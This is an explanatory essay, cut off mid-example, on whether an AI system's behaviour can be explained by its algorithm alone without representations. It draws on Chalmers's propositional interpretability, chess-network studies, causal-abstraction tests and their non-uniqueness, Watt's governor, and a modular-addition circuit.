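# Can an AI system's behaviour be explained by its algorithm alone, without representations?

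## What is an algorithmic explanation, and what is it being compared with?

An algorithmic explanation of an AI system's behaviour mentions only the system's operations, internal states, inputs and outputs, and exchanges with the environment, and not what any internal state stands for. Most explanations that people give of one another do depend on what internal states stand for. For example, a driver took the side road because she believed there was a jam ahead and wanted to be home by six. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a science of behaviour needs to mention beliefs and wants. The question has come back with artificial neural networks because anyone with full access to a network can read every number inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

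David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher at New York University, allows in a January 2025 draft paper that an algorithmic explanation of everything an AI system does may be possible in principle. But he thinks such an explanation would be hard for people to understand, would not show why the system acted, and would miss generalizations, or statements that cover many cases.

### Networks and agents

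A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of simple operations. The input, such as a sentence or a chess position, enters as a list of numbers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers in its input *x* by weights *W*, sums the results, adds constants *b* and applies a fixed non-linear function *f*, which gives *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The results are the layer's activations, which become the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a score for each piece of text that could come next, and in some chess networks is a score for each move. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another.

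During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps, over many examples, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. No programmer writes down the steps by which a trained network gets from input to output, so researchers have to discover them afterwards, in work they call interpretability.

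A network on its own computes an output and stops, whereas an agent's output changes something outside it, and that change comes back as a new input. A chess program sends a move, the opponent answers, and the new position goes into the network. A language model becomes an agent when the software around it runs the commands it writes and adds the results to its input text. An agent's behaviour over time therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its weights, so an algorithmic explanation may mention exchanges with the environment. Chalmers counts a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history among the algorithmic facts about it.

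### From algorithms to attitudes

Chalmers first divides interpretability into behavioural interpretability, which studies only inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a system's internals. He then divides mechanistic work by what researchers are looking for. In algorithmic work, they identify the steps of the processing, for instance by finding a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one recognizable step. In representational work, they study what the internal states stand for. Chalmers calls this conceptual interpretability when researchers look for single concepts, such as *cat* or *bridge*, and propositional interpretability when they look for something with the form of a whole thought, such as a belief that the bridge is red. He wants researchers to develop propositional interpretability.

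A proposition is something that can be true or false, and a propositional attitude is a state directed at one. *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a press summary published by The Decoder in March 2026, gives the example of a person who believes that it is raining and wishes that it were not, and so has two attitudes to one proposition. Which attitudes a person has also depends on how they think of the subject. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?* that a person can think Picasso came from Spain and yet not think so of whoever painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, if they don't know that it was Picasso. Attitudes help explain what people do because rough generalizations link them to action. The most familiar, which Frankish gives, is that people tend to do what they believe will satisfy their desires.

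A list of active concepts does not show how the concepts combine into a proposition, or what attitude the system takes towards that proposition. Chalmers illustrates the first gap with the instruction "don't kill humans". The concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in a system that processes this instruction, and also in one that processes the opposite instruction, so a researcher who knows only which concepts are active cannot tell the two apart. The Decoder describes a case that illustrates the second gap. When the concept *war* is active, the system may believe that a war is going on, or it may be trying to bring one about. To tell which, a researcher would need to know the system's attitude as well as the complete proposition.

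Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether machines have beliefs by using a broader class, generalized propositional attitudes, which includes the models and goals of systems that may have no mind. His example is the thermostat. It has a goal, a certain room temperature, and a state that tracks the present temperature, and we can say so without supposing that it is conscious. The thermostat also illustrates the two principles he finds in most theories of what makes a state stand for something, which are information and use. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms, so its shape carries information about the temperature. The device uses that information when the bent strip switches off the heating. Both are facts about the device and its surroundings, so ascribing an attitude to the machine doesn't require anything further in it. Chalmers hopes to work out the attitudes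 from the algorithmic facts, together with facts about the environment where those matter.

Theorists disagree about how much a system's internal states matter to whether it has beliefs. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses "Representationalist" for the view that a system has a belief only if it contains a state that carries information, has a content that can be true or false, and plays the causal role of a belief. Interpretivists ask only whether the system's behaviour makes sense as that of a believer. This idea is close to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. Chalmers's later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* borrows from interpretivism. It describes the partners in conversations with language models as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and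 quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether the beliefs are real.

Not everyone accepts a standard for attitudes that is so easy to meet. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that mostly turned its users' remarks back into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them. He thinks that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind, not degree, and that philosophers must eventually decide which systems have real desires. If nearly any device has goals in the generalized sense, then showing that an AI system has them proves little, and it matters more whether mentioning them explains anything.

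### One chess move, described twice

Chalmers calls recording a system's attitudes "thought logging", and he made up a chess example to show what such a log might contain. A chess program has the goal of winning the game. It judges that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, with a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then has the goal of making that move, and it makes the move.

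An algorithmic account of the same move would give the model's activations, the weights that produced them and the order of the operations, without mentioning the goal of winning. Take BT4, a transformer from the Leela Chess Zero family of chess programs. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, one input position for each of the 64 squares, and 1,024 numbers for every square. That makes 65,536 numbers after each layer and close to a million over all 15 layers for a single move, not counting intermediate results within the layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) explains that the last step in a Leela network calculates each move's score only from the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. So the account would end with a calculation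 from the numbers at the queen's square and at f8, and with the fact that the result was higher than the score of any other legal move.

The program also need not have a stage at which it visibly tries out moves. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100 with a single pass through the network per move. Other chess programs do search. In one procedure in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), the program builds a tree of possible continuations, compares the estimated values of the positions one move ahead and takes the move that leads to the highest. In a third design, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), transformers with up to 270 million weights learned from the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish to predict a value for every legal move. They too play without search. In such a network,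 the value given to Qf8 is a fairly obvious counterpart to the credence of 0.8. BT4's move-choosing network has no such obvious counterpart, because its scores rank the moves and do not estimate the chance of winning. Chalmers's four entries could describe a move by any of these programs.

It is easy to move from an algorithmic description to a representational one without noticing. In the look-ahead study of 2024, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's activations, picked out the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on the study's puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Both findings are representational by the definition above, because they are about what certain activations stand for,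 namely future moves and positions. Researchers would still naturally call them discoveries about the network's algorithm, since they concern the inside of the network. A strictly algorithmic description would cover only how much altering the activations at a given square changes the final scores.

### The objection and the reply

Chalmers considers the objection that one can in principle explain and predict all of an AI system's behaviour from algorithmic facts, perhaps along with its interaction with the environment, without invoking representations or propositional attitudes. For example, if the arithmetic already yields the chess move Qf8, citing the goal of winning seems to add nothing to the explanation.

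This objection differs from the claim that machines have no minds, and the thermostat example does not address it. Someone who raises it can agree that the chess program has goals in the generalized sense but deny that anyone needs to mention them. The objection also differs from the suggestion that belief and desire belong to an outdated theory that science should discard. Chalmers responds to that suggestion by saying that even if belief and desire turn out to be poor categories, it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without something like goals and models.

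Chalmers first concedes in his reply to the objection that such an explanation may be possible. He then names three weaknesses, which he says are familiar from the human case. People may find the explanation very hard to comprehend, as they would if it gave a million numbers for one queen move. It may predict the action without showing why the system performed it. And it may miss generalizations, such as what this move has in common with the program's next forty moves, or with the play of a program of another design. Chalmers says only that an explanation by generalized propositional attitudes may be comprehensible and may offer reasons and generalizations.

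Chalmers is an explanatory pluralist: he thinks most things worth explaining have more than one good explanation. He claims only that attitude-based explanations are useful for many purposes and have some virtues that algorithmic ones lack. He does not claim that they give the single best account of what an AI system does, and he says that an algorithmic explanation will often be the better predictor. A defender of algorithmic explanation could accept nearly all of this and still ask how large the virtues of attitude-based explanations are.

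The draft is little help with that question. Chalmers gives the reply five sentences and the pluralism four more. He does not say how well a person would have to understand an explanation, what sort of "why" he has in mind, or which generalizations would be lost. Most of the argument depends on the phrase about the human case, which refers to a long debate over whether psychology can do without beliefs and desires. Someone still has to take the arguments from that debate and test them on networks.

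The reply also doesn't fully address the objection, which rejects both representations and propositional attitudes, because it defends only the attitudes. Chalmers's own divisions allow an intermediate position, which explains the chess move by what the network represents about the board without mentioning what it believes or wants. If that were enough to make the move comprehensible, the first weakness would count against purely algorithmic explanation but wouldn't support an appeal to belief and desire.

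The paper's January 2025 draft has no text under the heading for its conclusion, and Chalmers promises further sections in the footnotes. No fuller version seems to have appeared. Chalmers's July 2026 curriculum vitae, *David Chalmers*, does not list the paper among his articles, though such lists often lag. The Decoder mentions no revision, and Friedman and Duede still cite the 2025 version in their May 2026 draft. Chalmers also gave a keynote lecture on the subject, but its abstract, in Underline's *Propositional Interpretability in Humans and AI Systems*, describes the general programme and does not address this objection.

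### Predicting, explaining how and explaining why

A good explanation might let us predict the chess program's move or show how the program arrived at it, and it is important to distinguish these. The surest way to predict the move is to run an exact copy of the program on the same position. Small differences in hardware aside, the copy will play Qf8, and an observer will know the move in advance without understanding how the program arrived at it. Explaining that requires identifying the steps and the parts of the network that produced the move.

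Explaining how a network chooses its moves does not guarantee that we can predict them either. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found a mechanism that passes information about later moves back to the choice of the current one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tested whether this mechanism breaks down on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", or works normally but is overridden. It concluded that learned priors, roughly the network's habits about which moves tend to be good, override it. Someone who knew only the look-ahead mechanism, even perfectly, would have predicted the wrong move.

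"Why did it play Qf8?" can be a question about causes or about reasons. The algorithmic account answers the question about causes very well: Qf8 got the highest score because these weights acted on this position. A reason is a consideration in light of which the move makes sense to the player, and the toy log includes one, namely that Qf8 will probably win. Chalmers's charge that an algorithmic explanation leaves out why the move was made can only be about reasons, because it would be plainly false about causes. He also separates the two questions in his plans for the log. He would like to attach to each attitude the earlier attitudes that supported it, chiefly for ordinary users, and the mechanisms responsible for it, chiefly for scientists.

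His concession about prediction therefore weakens his position less than it might seem to, because someone can predict a move without being able to give a reason for it. But a reason, unlike a prediction, has to be faithful, meaning that it must match the process that produced the behaviour. Suppose that Qf8 does win, but the network chose it only because queen moves of that kind were usually good in training, without any processing of what would follow. The log would then contain the correct move and a sensible reason for it, but its second entry, the judgement that Qf8 will win, would be false as a description of the program.

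## Could the algorithm and the environment account for everything a system does?

The objection that Chalmers considers needs only two premises. An AI system's next output follows from its weights, its current input and any random numbers that its software draws. The environment then responds to that output and supplies the next input. Repeating these steps gives everything the system ever does. Write *W* for the weights, *x*ₜ for the input at step *t*, *r*ₜ for the random numbers and *e*ₜ for the state of the surroundings:

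- output: *a*ₜ = *F*(*W*, *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)
- next state of the surroundings: *e*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*e*ₜ, *a*ₜ)
- next input: *x*ₜ₊₁ = *S*(*e*ₜ₊₁)

*F* is the network's arithmetic, *G* is the way the surroundings change, and *S* is whatever turns the surroundings into numbers, such as a camera. Any memory the system keeps, such as the text of a conversation so far, counts as part of the input. Anyone who knew these functions, the starting state and the random numbers could work out each output and the next input in turn, without asking what any activation stands for.

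### A smoke alarm with one hidden unit

A network small enough to work by hand shows how this goes. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and one hidden unit *h*:

*h* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1)
*y* = 3*h* − 1

The device acts if *y* is above 0.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | *y* | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
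| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no |

Suppose an engineer explains that *x*₁ means smoke, *x*₂ means that an alarm is already ringing, and acting means ringing the bell. The table now makes sense, because the device raises the alarm when there is smoke and nobody has raised it yet. But the arithmetic that predicts *y* is the same as before, and it doesn't depend on what the variables represent. The same weights could also run a shop door, with *x*₁ for a customer outside, *x*₂ for a door that is already open, and opening the door as the action.

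The same holds when the device interacts with its surroundings. Smoke in a quiet room gives the input (1,0), so the bell rings. The ringing switches *x*₂ on, the input becomes (1,1), and the device does nothing further. We need to know that the output wire leads to a bell and that a sensor picks up the sound to predict the second input. These are causal facts about the surroundings, and an algorithmic explanation may use them. It may even include the fact that smoke switches *x*₁ on, but not the claim that *x*₁ stands for smoke. This distinction is slight, because the principles of information and use that Chalmers applies to the thermostat would make *x*₁ stand for smoke largely because of such facts.

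Philosophers who think that content depends on the environment have a further reason to accept the point about prediction. Chalmers cites Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers hold a different liquid that looks like water. A person here and a duplicate there use the word "water" for different substances. Similarly, two devices with the same weights could have states with different contents and still produce the same output from every input. Chalmers believes that mental states also have a narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, but narrow content cannot change the device's arithmetic either.

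The equations leave out whether an alarm is false. If steam from a shower switches *x*₁ on, they correctly predict that the bell will ring, and nothing in the arithmetic goes wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list the possibility of misrepresentation as one of three conditions for a state to represent something, alongside information and use. We can call the alarm false only if we take *x*₁ to stand for smoke. A defender of algorithmic explanation can accept this and reply that calling the alarm false does not help us predict what the device will do.

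### Randomness, long runs and people

The software around a language model usually turns the network's scores into probabilities and draws the next piece of text at random. An ordinary computer makes the draw using a procedure that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. If a physical source of noise supplied the numbers instead, the equations would give only probabilities, but knowing the system's beliefs and goals wouldn't let us predict the noise either.

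Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round numbers and the result can then depend on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1000 and gets 1000, then adds another 4 and gets 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1010. Chips that split a long sum among many parallel units do not always combine the parts in the same order. When two candidate words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then differ too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as deterministic functions and experiments on them as perfectly reproducible. That is true of the mathematical function but not of every run on real hardware. The premise about the next output therefore has to include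 the order of operations as well as the weights, input and seed. That order is also a fact about the processing, so including it barely weakens the argument.

Long-run behaviour is harder to predict. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A single pass through a network always stops because it has a fixed number of operations. But an agent that can write to an external memory and act in a loop can run other programs, and if its memory had no limit, no general method could answer every question of the form "will it ever do this?" Real memories are finite, so such questions can be answered in principle, though finding the answer could take far longer than anyone can wait. The argument therefore shows that one can compute each next step, but not that there is a shortcut to what the system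 will do in a million steps. Explaining the system by its beliefs and goals cannot overcome the limit Turing proved either, though it may offer a rule of thumb that is usually right.

Many AI systems have people in their environment, and for those systems *G* has to cover what people do. Suppose that a language model tells a customer that her refund will take a month. The model's next input is whatever she types in reply. In principle we could predict her reply from the physics of her brain, but nobody can do that in practice. We would instead predict that she will complain, because she wants her money and believes that a month is too long. This prediction mentions no content in the model's states, so it technically meets the definition of an algorithmic explanation, but it depends on the customer's beliefs and desires. The problem doesn't arise for past conversations, because we can use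 a log of the customer's messages instead of a theory of the customer.

These limits don't undermine the in-principle argument as a claim about prediction. It is weaker as a claim about explanation, because a copy of the chess program predicts a move without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how well an explanation fits a network by how closely the intermediate states it gives match the network's activations. A copy would match perfectly, but they also want an explanation to compress what it explains into something a person can grasp.

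Philosophers and neuroscientists made the same point about brains long before anyone could examine the inside of a large neural network. Geiger and colleagues imagine a scientist who can record and alter any neural activity with unlimited precision. They cite authors from across half a century, including Putnam and Fodor, who thought that such a scientist would still be far from a good explanation of thought. The scientist would still need a higher-level description of the procedure that the neural activity carries out.

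### Does an algorithm need content?

Some philosophers hold that a system has no algorithm unless its states have representational content. The slogan for this view, "no computation without representation", comes from Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher who thought that beliefs and desires involve sentences in an inner language of thought.

Fodor held that mental processes respond only to something like the shapes of the inner sentences, never to their truth or reference, which is consistent with the smoke-alarm calculation. As Crane (1990) explains in *The Language of Thought*, he needed content to account for inference. Someone who believes that if *p* then *q*, and also believes *p*, tends to go on to believe *q*. Fodor's theory is that one inner sentence causes the next in a way that mirrors the logical relation between their meanings. Without the meanings, we can still describe a chain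 of causes, but we can't describe it as an inference.

Crane goes further and argues that the inner language could not even have a syntax, or grammar, without a semantics. He criticizes a definition of Fodor's, on which syntactic properties are those that one can specify without mentioning meaning. Crane replies that this can't be enough, since the chemical properties of an inner sentence also fit the definition and nobody thinks they are part of its grammar. Shape doesn't settle a sentence's grammar either. "The pope likes fish" has the same grammar in capitals as in small letters, while "Flying planes can be dangerous" has one shape and two grammatical structures. Something must determine which physical differences between symbols matter. Crane concludes that if there is a language of thought, it must have a semantics as well as a syntax, which would rule out Stephen Stich's proposal for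 a psychology of syntax alone.

Crane discusses a system of sentence-like symbols, and he says that neural networks need a fuller treatment than he can give them. But a version of his problem arises for any computer, because we can't tell from the voltages alone which logical function a component computes. A component that puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high is an AND gate if high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0. If the meanings are swapped, the same component is an OR gate, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is.

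Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, replies without appealing to content. On his account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to process its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of or what they mean. The component follows a single rule about high and low voltages, which is enough to make it a computing device, and AND and OR are two ways of labelling that rule. But the account requires a fact about what the mechanism is for, which goes somewhat beyond its wiring.

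Chalmers's own theory of computation uses causal structure to answer Putnam and John Searle's worry that computation might be trivial. Any rock passes through a long series of physical states, which someone ingenious enough could pair with the successive states of a word processor. As Geiger and colleagues describe the theory, Chalmers requires the system to divide into parts whose causal relations have the same structure as the transitions in the computation. He models a computation as an automaton whose state is a list of values rather than a single value, so each item on the list needs its own physical part. The rock fails because its parts don't affect one another in the right way. The requirement doesn't refer to content, which fits well with his concession to the objection.

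Frances Egan, another American philosopher, takes a position between these and Fodor's. She thinks that a computational theory of a mental capacity specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Everyday content, such as *edge* or *smoke*, belongs to what she calls an "intentional gloss", an informal commentary that connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain. We choose the gloss partly to suit our purposes. For the smoke alarm, the theory would specify the function from (*x*₁, *x*₂) to an action. The gloss would be "It rings when there is smoke and no alarm yet", and in the shop we would replace it with one about customers. Without the gloss, we wouldn't know what the function has to do with fires, but the mechanism would still compute the same function if we changed the gloss or removed it.

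Egan's view seems to support the defender of algorithmic explanation on all but one point. As part of the theory proper, she does allow the states of a computing mechanism mathematical content, meaning that they represent the function's numerical inputs and outputs. Numbers can be content under the definition used here. So if a pattern of charges in a chip counts as an activation of 0.5 only because it stands for the number 0.5, then even a list of activations involves some representation. A strict opponent of representations could answer, as Piccinini might, that "0.5" is merely our label for a physical state with certain effects. Either way, Chalmers gains little from mathematical content, because it does not include smoke, a chess position or a wish to win.

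### Testing whether a network runs a given algorithm

Philosophers ask what it takes for any system to carry out an algorithm, while interpretability researchers need to know whether a particular network carries out a particular one. Many of these researchers use a test called causal abstraction. They write down a candidate algorithm with at least one intermediate step, choose a place in the network that might correspond to that step, and check whether changing the step in the algorithm and changing that place in the network have matching effects.

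The smoke alarm passes such a test. The candidate algorithm first computes *S*, which is 1 if there is smoke and no alarm and 0 otherwise, and then acts if *S* is 1. We match *S* with *h*. If we run the network on (0,0) but replace its value of *h* with 1, its value from a run on (1,0), the output changes from −1 to 2 and the device acts. Replacing *S* in the algorithm in the same way also produces an action. The algorithm and the network agree for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score a candidate algorithm by the share of swaps on which it and the network agree.

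A rival algorithm can give the right action for every input and still fail the test. One such algorithm first computes whether *both* inputs are on, then acts if *x*₁ is on and the inputs are not both on. But *h* is 0 for both (1,1) and (0,0), so no place in the network records whether both inputs are on. In this tiny case, interventions distinguish two algorithms that nobody could tell apart by watching the device.

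Real networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers translate the activations into new coordinates before matching them to an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that judges whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are the same in both pairs or different in both. The natural algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. No individual units in the trained network matched these steps, but the steps appeared once the researchers rotated the space of activations. Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it under some suitable translation. Recent results show that whether a system meets this condition depends heavily on which translations count as suitable.

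### One network, thousands of algorithms

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and they searched in two directions.

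When the researchers looked for circuits first, they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates. When they started from algorithms, they tested two of the 56 ways to build XOR that their search had produced. Both fitted the network perfectly under interventions, in a total of 159 placements. Altogether, this one small network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another because they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. The researchers deliberately left out relabellings that merely swap 0 and 1, which turn an AND gate into an OR gate.

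As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. These are still toy systems, and they accept that large language models may behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in larger models should show why.

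Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that the explanations conflict. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that allows it, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions. But the explanations conflicted even though Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the standard of success fixed, so this differs from the harmless pluralism Chalmers has in mind, in which different explanations serve different purposes.

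Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If we allow any reversible translation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given some fairly mild conditions. The most important condition is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. It fails for the smoke alarm, where three inputs give *h* = 0, but they argue that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it if we ignore rounding. When the condition holds, a flexible enough translation can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's intermediate step, and select activations that lead to the required output. In effect the translation carries out the algorithm, even though we attribute the algorithm to the network.

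The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that can't. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. When they used a neural network as the translation, their candidate algorithm matched models with random weights on 100% of interventions. It also matched small trained models that never learned the task. We learn nothing from the claim that a network runs an algorithm if the claim is equally true of a network that can't do the task.

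However, when the researchers trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists. Testing whether a translation works on new cases may therefore distinguish a real finding from an artefact. Another way to guard against artefacts is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the Pythia experiments, linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, as they should if the test is a good one.

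Even simple translations can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine taking a language model that correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects and adding a unit that registers whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing. A linear translation can combine this unit with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Swapping the combined value between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", so the model appears to choose verbs by gender even though it doesn't. The researchers found connections of this sort in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network.

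### What remains firm

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a limited number of interventions can establish a claim about how a network computes, at a chosen risk of error. They tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, and 220 passed. Their claims about circuit size were modest, for example that some set of at most three attention heads carries the information a task needs. Such a claim can be true even if several sets carry that information, so certifying it does not require a unique circuit. The paper also confirms that behaviour does not reliably reveal mechanism. Thirty networks all tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, but ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

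Stronger assumptions can restore uniqueness. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a known method for finding causal structure will identify a causal abstraction of a system, given a condition that suits systems in which many small parts do similar work. A given network may not meet such a condition, and researchers often don't say whether it does. *Position* (2026) makes this criticism of the whole field. For example, experiments that swap activations assume that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and the paper notes that a well-known study of ten attention heads in GPT-2 did not state whether its circuit accounted for them all.

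The objection to Chalmers relies on the algorithmic facts being secure, and the weights, activations and operations are. These results don't cast doubt on any number in the XOR network, and the in-principle argument depends only on the numbers. But "algorithm" can also mean the short procedure that someone might write down to explain what the numbers achieve. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the two using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, in which matrix multiplication belongs to the level of implementation and the procedure to a level above it. They also hold that each network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, but the existing tests do not identify it.

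Someone who wants to explain a network by its algorithm alone therefore needs a reason to prefer one procedure to the others that pass. Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 result and conclude that systems implement algorithms so easily that implementation alone does not explain what they do. They describe a circuit for the two-pairs task that computes the final answer from all four items in a single step. Under a suitable translation, it counts as implementing the natural algorithm, which compares each pair separately, yet few people would say that it solves the task this way. They mainly want a good explanation to predict what the system does with new kinds of input, such as arrows in place of faces. That standard does not refer to content. Other philosophers would narrow the candidates by asking what the system's states represent, which would make the algorithm depend on content.

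The second course runs into a problem if, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, an intermediate state gets its content largely from its place in the algorithm. On this view, a unit comes to represent "these two are the same" by carrying out the step that compares them. If two procedures fit a network equally well but give the same unit different roles, they also give it different contents. A supporter of representations then can't use content to choose between the procedures without an independent way of telling what the unit represents.

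## Do algorithmic explanations of real networks avoid representations?

Researchers have worked out in detail how a few small trained networks do their tasks, so we can check whether any step in their explanations depends on what a state stands for. We start with a much older machine, which engineers explained without using the idea of representation.

### The governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed. The flywheel drives an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

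The philosopher Tim van Gelder made this machine famous among philosophers of mind in a 1995 paper, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* He compared it with an imaginary governor that measures the engine's speed, calculates a correction to the valve, makes it and starts again. According to *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog summary of the paper, van Gelder thinks cognition comes from dynamical systems, whose parts change together over time as the real governor's do.

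If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, *l* their length and ω the engine's speed, the arms obey this equation:

θ″ = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

Here θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes and θ″ is its acceleration. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, where *n* relates the engine's speed to the spindle's. The second is gravity and the third is friction at the hinges. The arms settle where the first two terms balance, at cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60° at 60 turns a minute. A second equation gives the valve's effect on the engine's speed, and the two equations together predict what the governor does.

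Van Gelder argued that we should call something a representation only if doing so helps explain the system, and he noted that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also thought that "standing for" is too simple to describe the relation between two things that continuously change each other.

William Bechtel disagreed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), he replied that it doesn't matter whether engineers use the word "representation". The flywheel, the spindle arms and the valve work by different physical principles, namely steam pressure, centrifugal force and mechanical linkage. He argued that to understand why the device as a whole works, we have to see that the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed and that the valve uses it as such.

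Bechtel is right that the valve would be useless if the arms didn't track the speed, but the equations already include that fact. We can remove the words "stands in for" from his explanation, keep the three components and their connections, and still show how the governor holds the speed steady. Tonneau thinks the two philosophers most likely disagreed because they had different conceptions of representation. If so, whether networks contain representations also depends on how much we require of something before we call it a representation.

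### Ramsey's job description

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks for more than Bechtel does. Under his "job-description challenge", anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system. A theory of what the state means isn't enough, because it doesn't explain what the state does for the system by having that meaning. In a review of the book, Sprevak identifies two conditions in the job description. The state must have causal effects, and its content must not depend on someone interpreting it.

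Ramsey's main target is what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly causes it. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018) lists his examples, which include cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog that respond to flies, and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. Ramsey thinks that such states are only relay circuits, which respond to one thing and cause another. The governor's arms seem to be such a relay. Ward (2026) proposes that a state directs behaviour only if it can bring about its outcome through different kinds of behaviour. The arms also fail this test, because they can only move the valve.

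Ramsey accepts two other uses of the word "representation". If we explain how a system does a large calculation by dividing it into smaller ones, their inputs and outputs have to represent something. And if a system solves a problem with an internal model, the parts of the model stand in for parts of what it models. He found both uses in classical theories, which treat the mind as a program that works on symbols. He thought that theories based on neural networks mostly described relays and called them representations. But he was judging theories of the mind, and a trained network whose workings we know might still have representations in one of the two senses he accepts.

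### Adding numbers on a circle

One of the best-understood algorithms in a trained network adds two numbers modulo 113, like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it learned to answer the rest.

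Each number has its own input line, and the network receives a pair of numbers as two lines switched on. In this network, the first step converts each number *a* into activations that follow cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113), for five whole numbers *k* called frequencies. Each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around a circle in its own order. With *k* = 1, they are in the usual order, so 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. Their cosines and sines are (0.75, −0.66) for 100 and (0.44, 0.90) for 20.

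The second step combines the two pairs. If *A* and *B* are the angles, two school identities give the cosine and sine of their sum:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*
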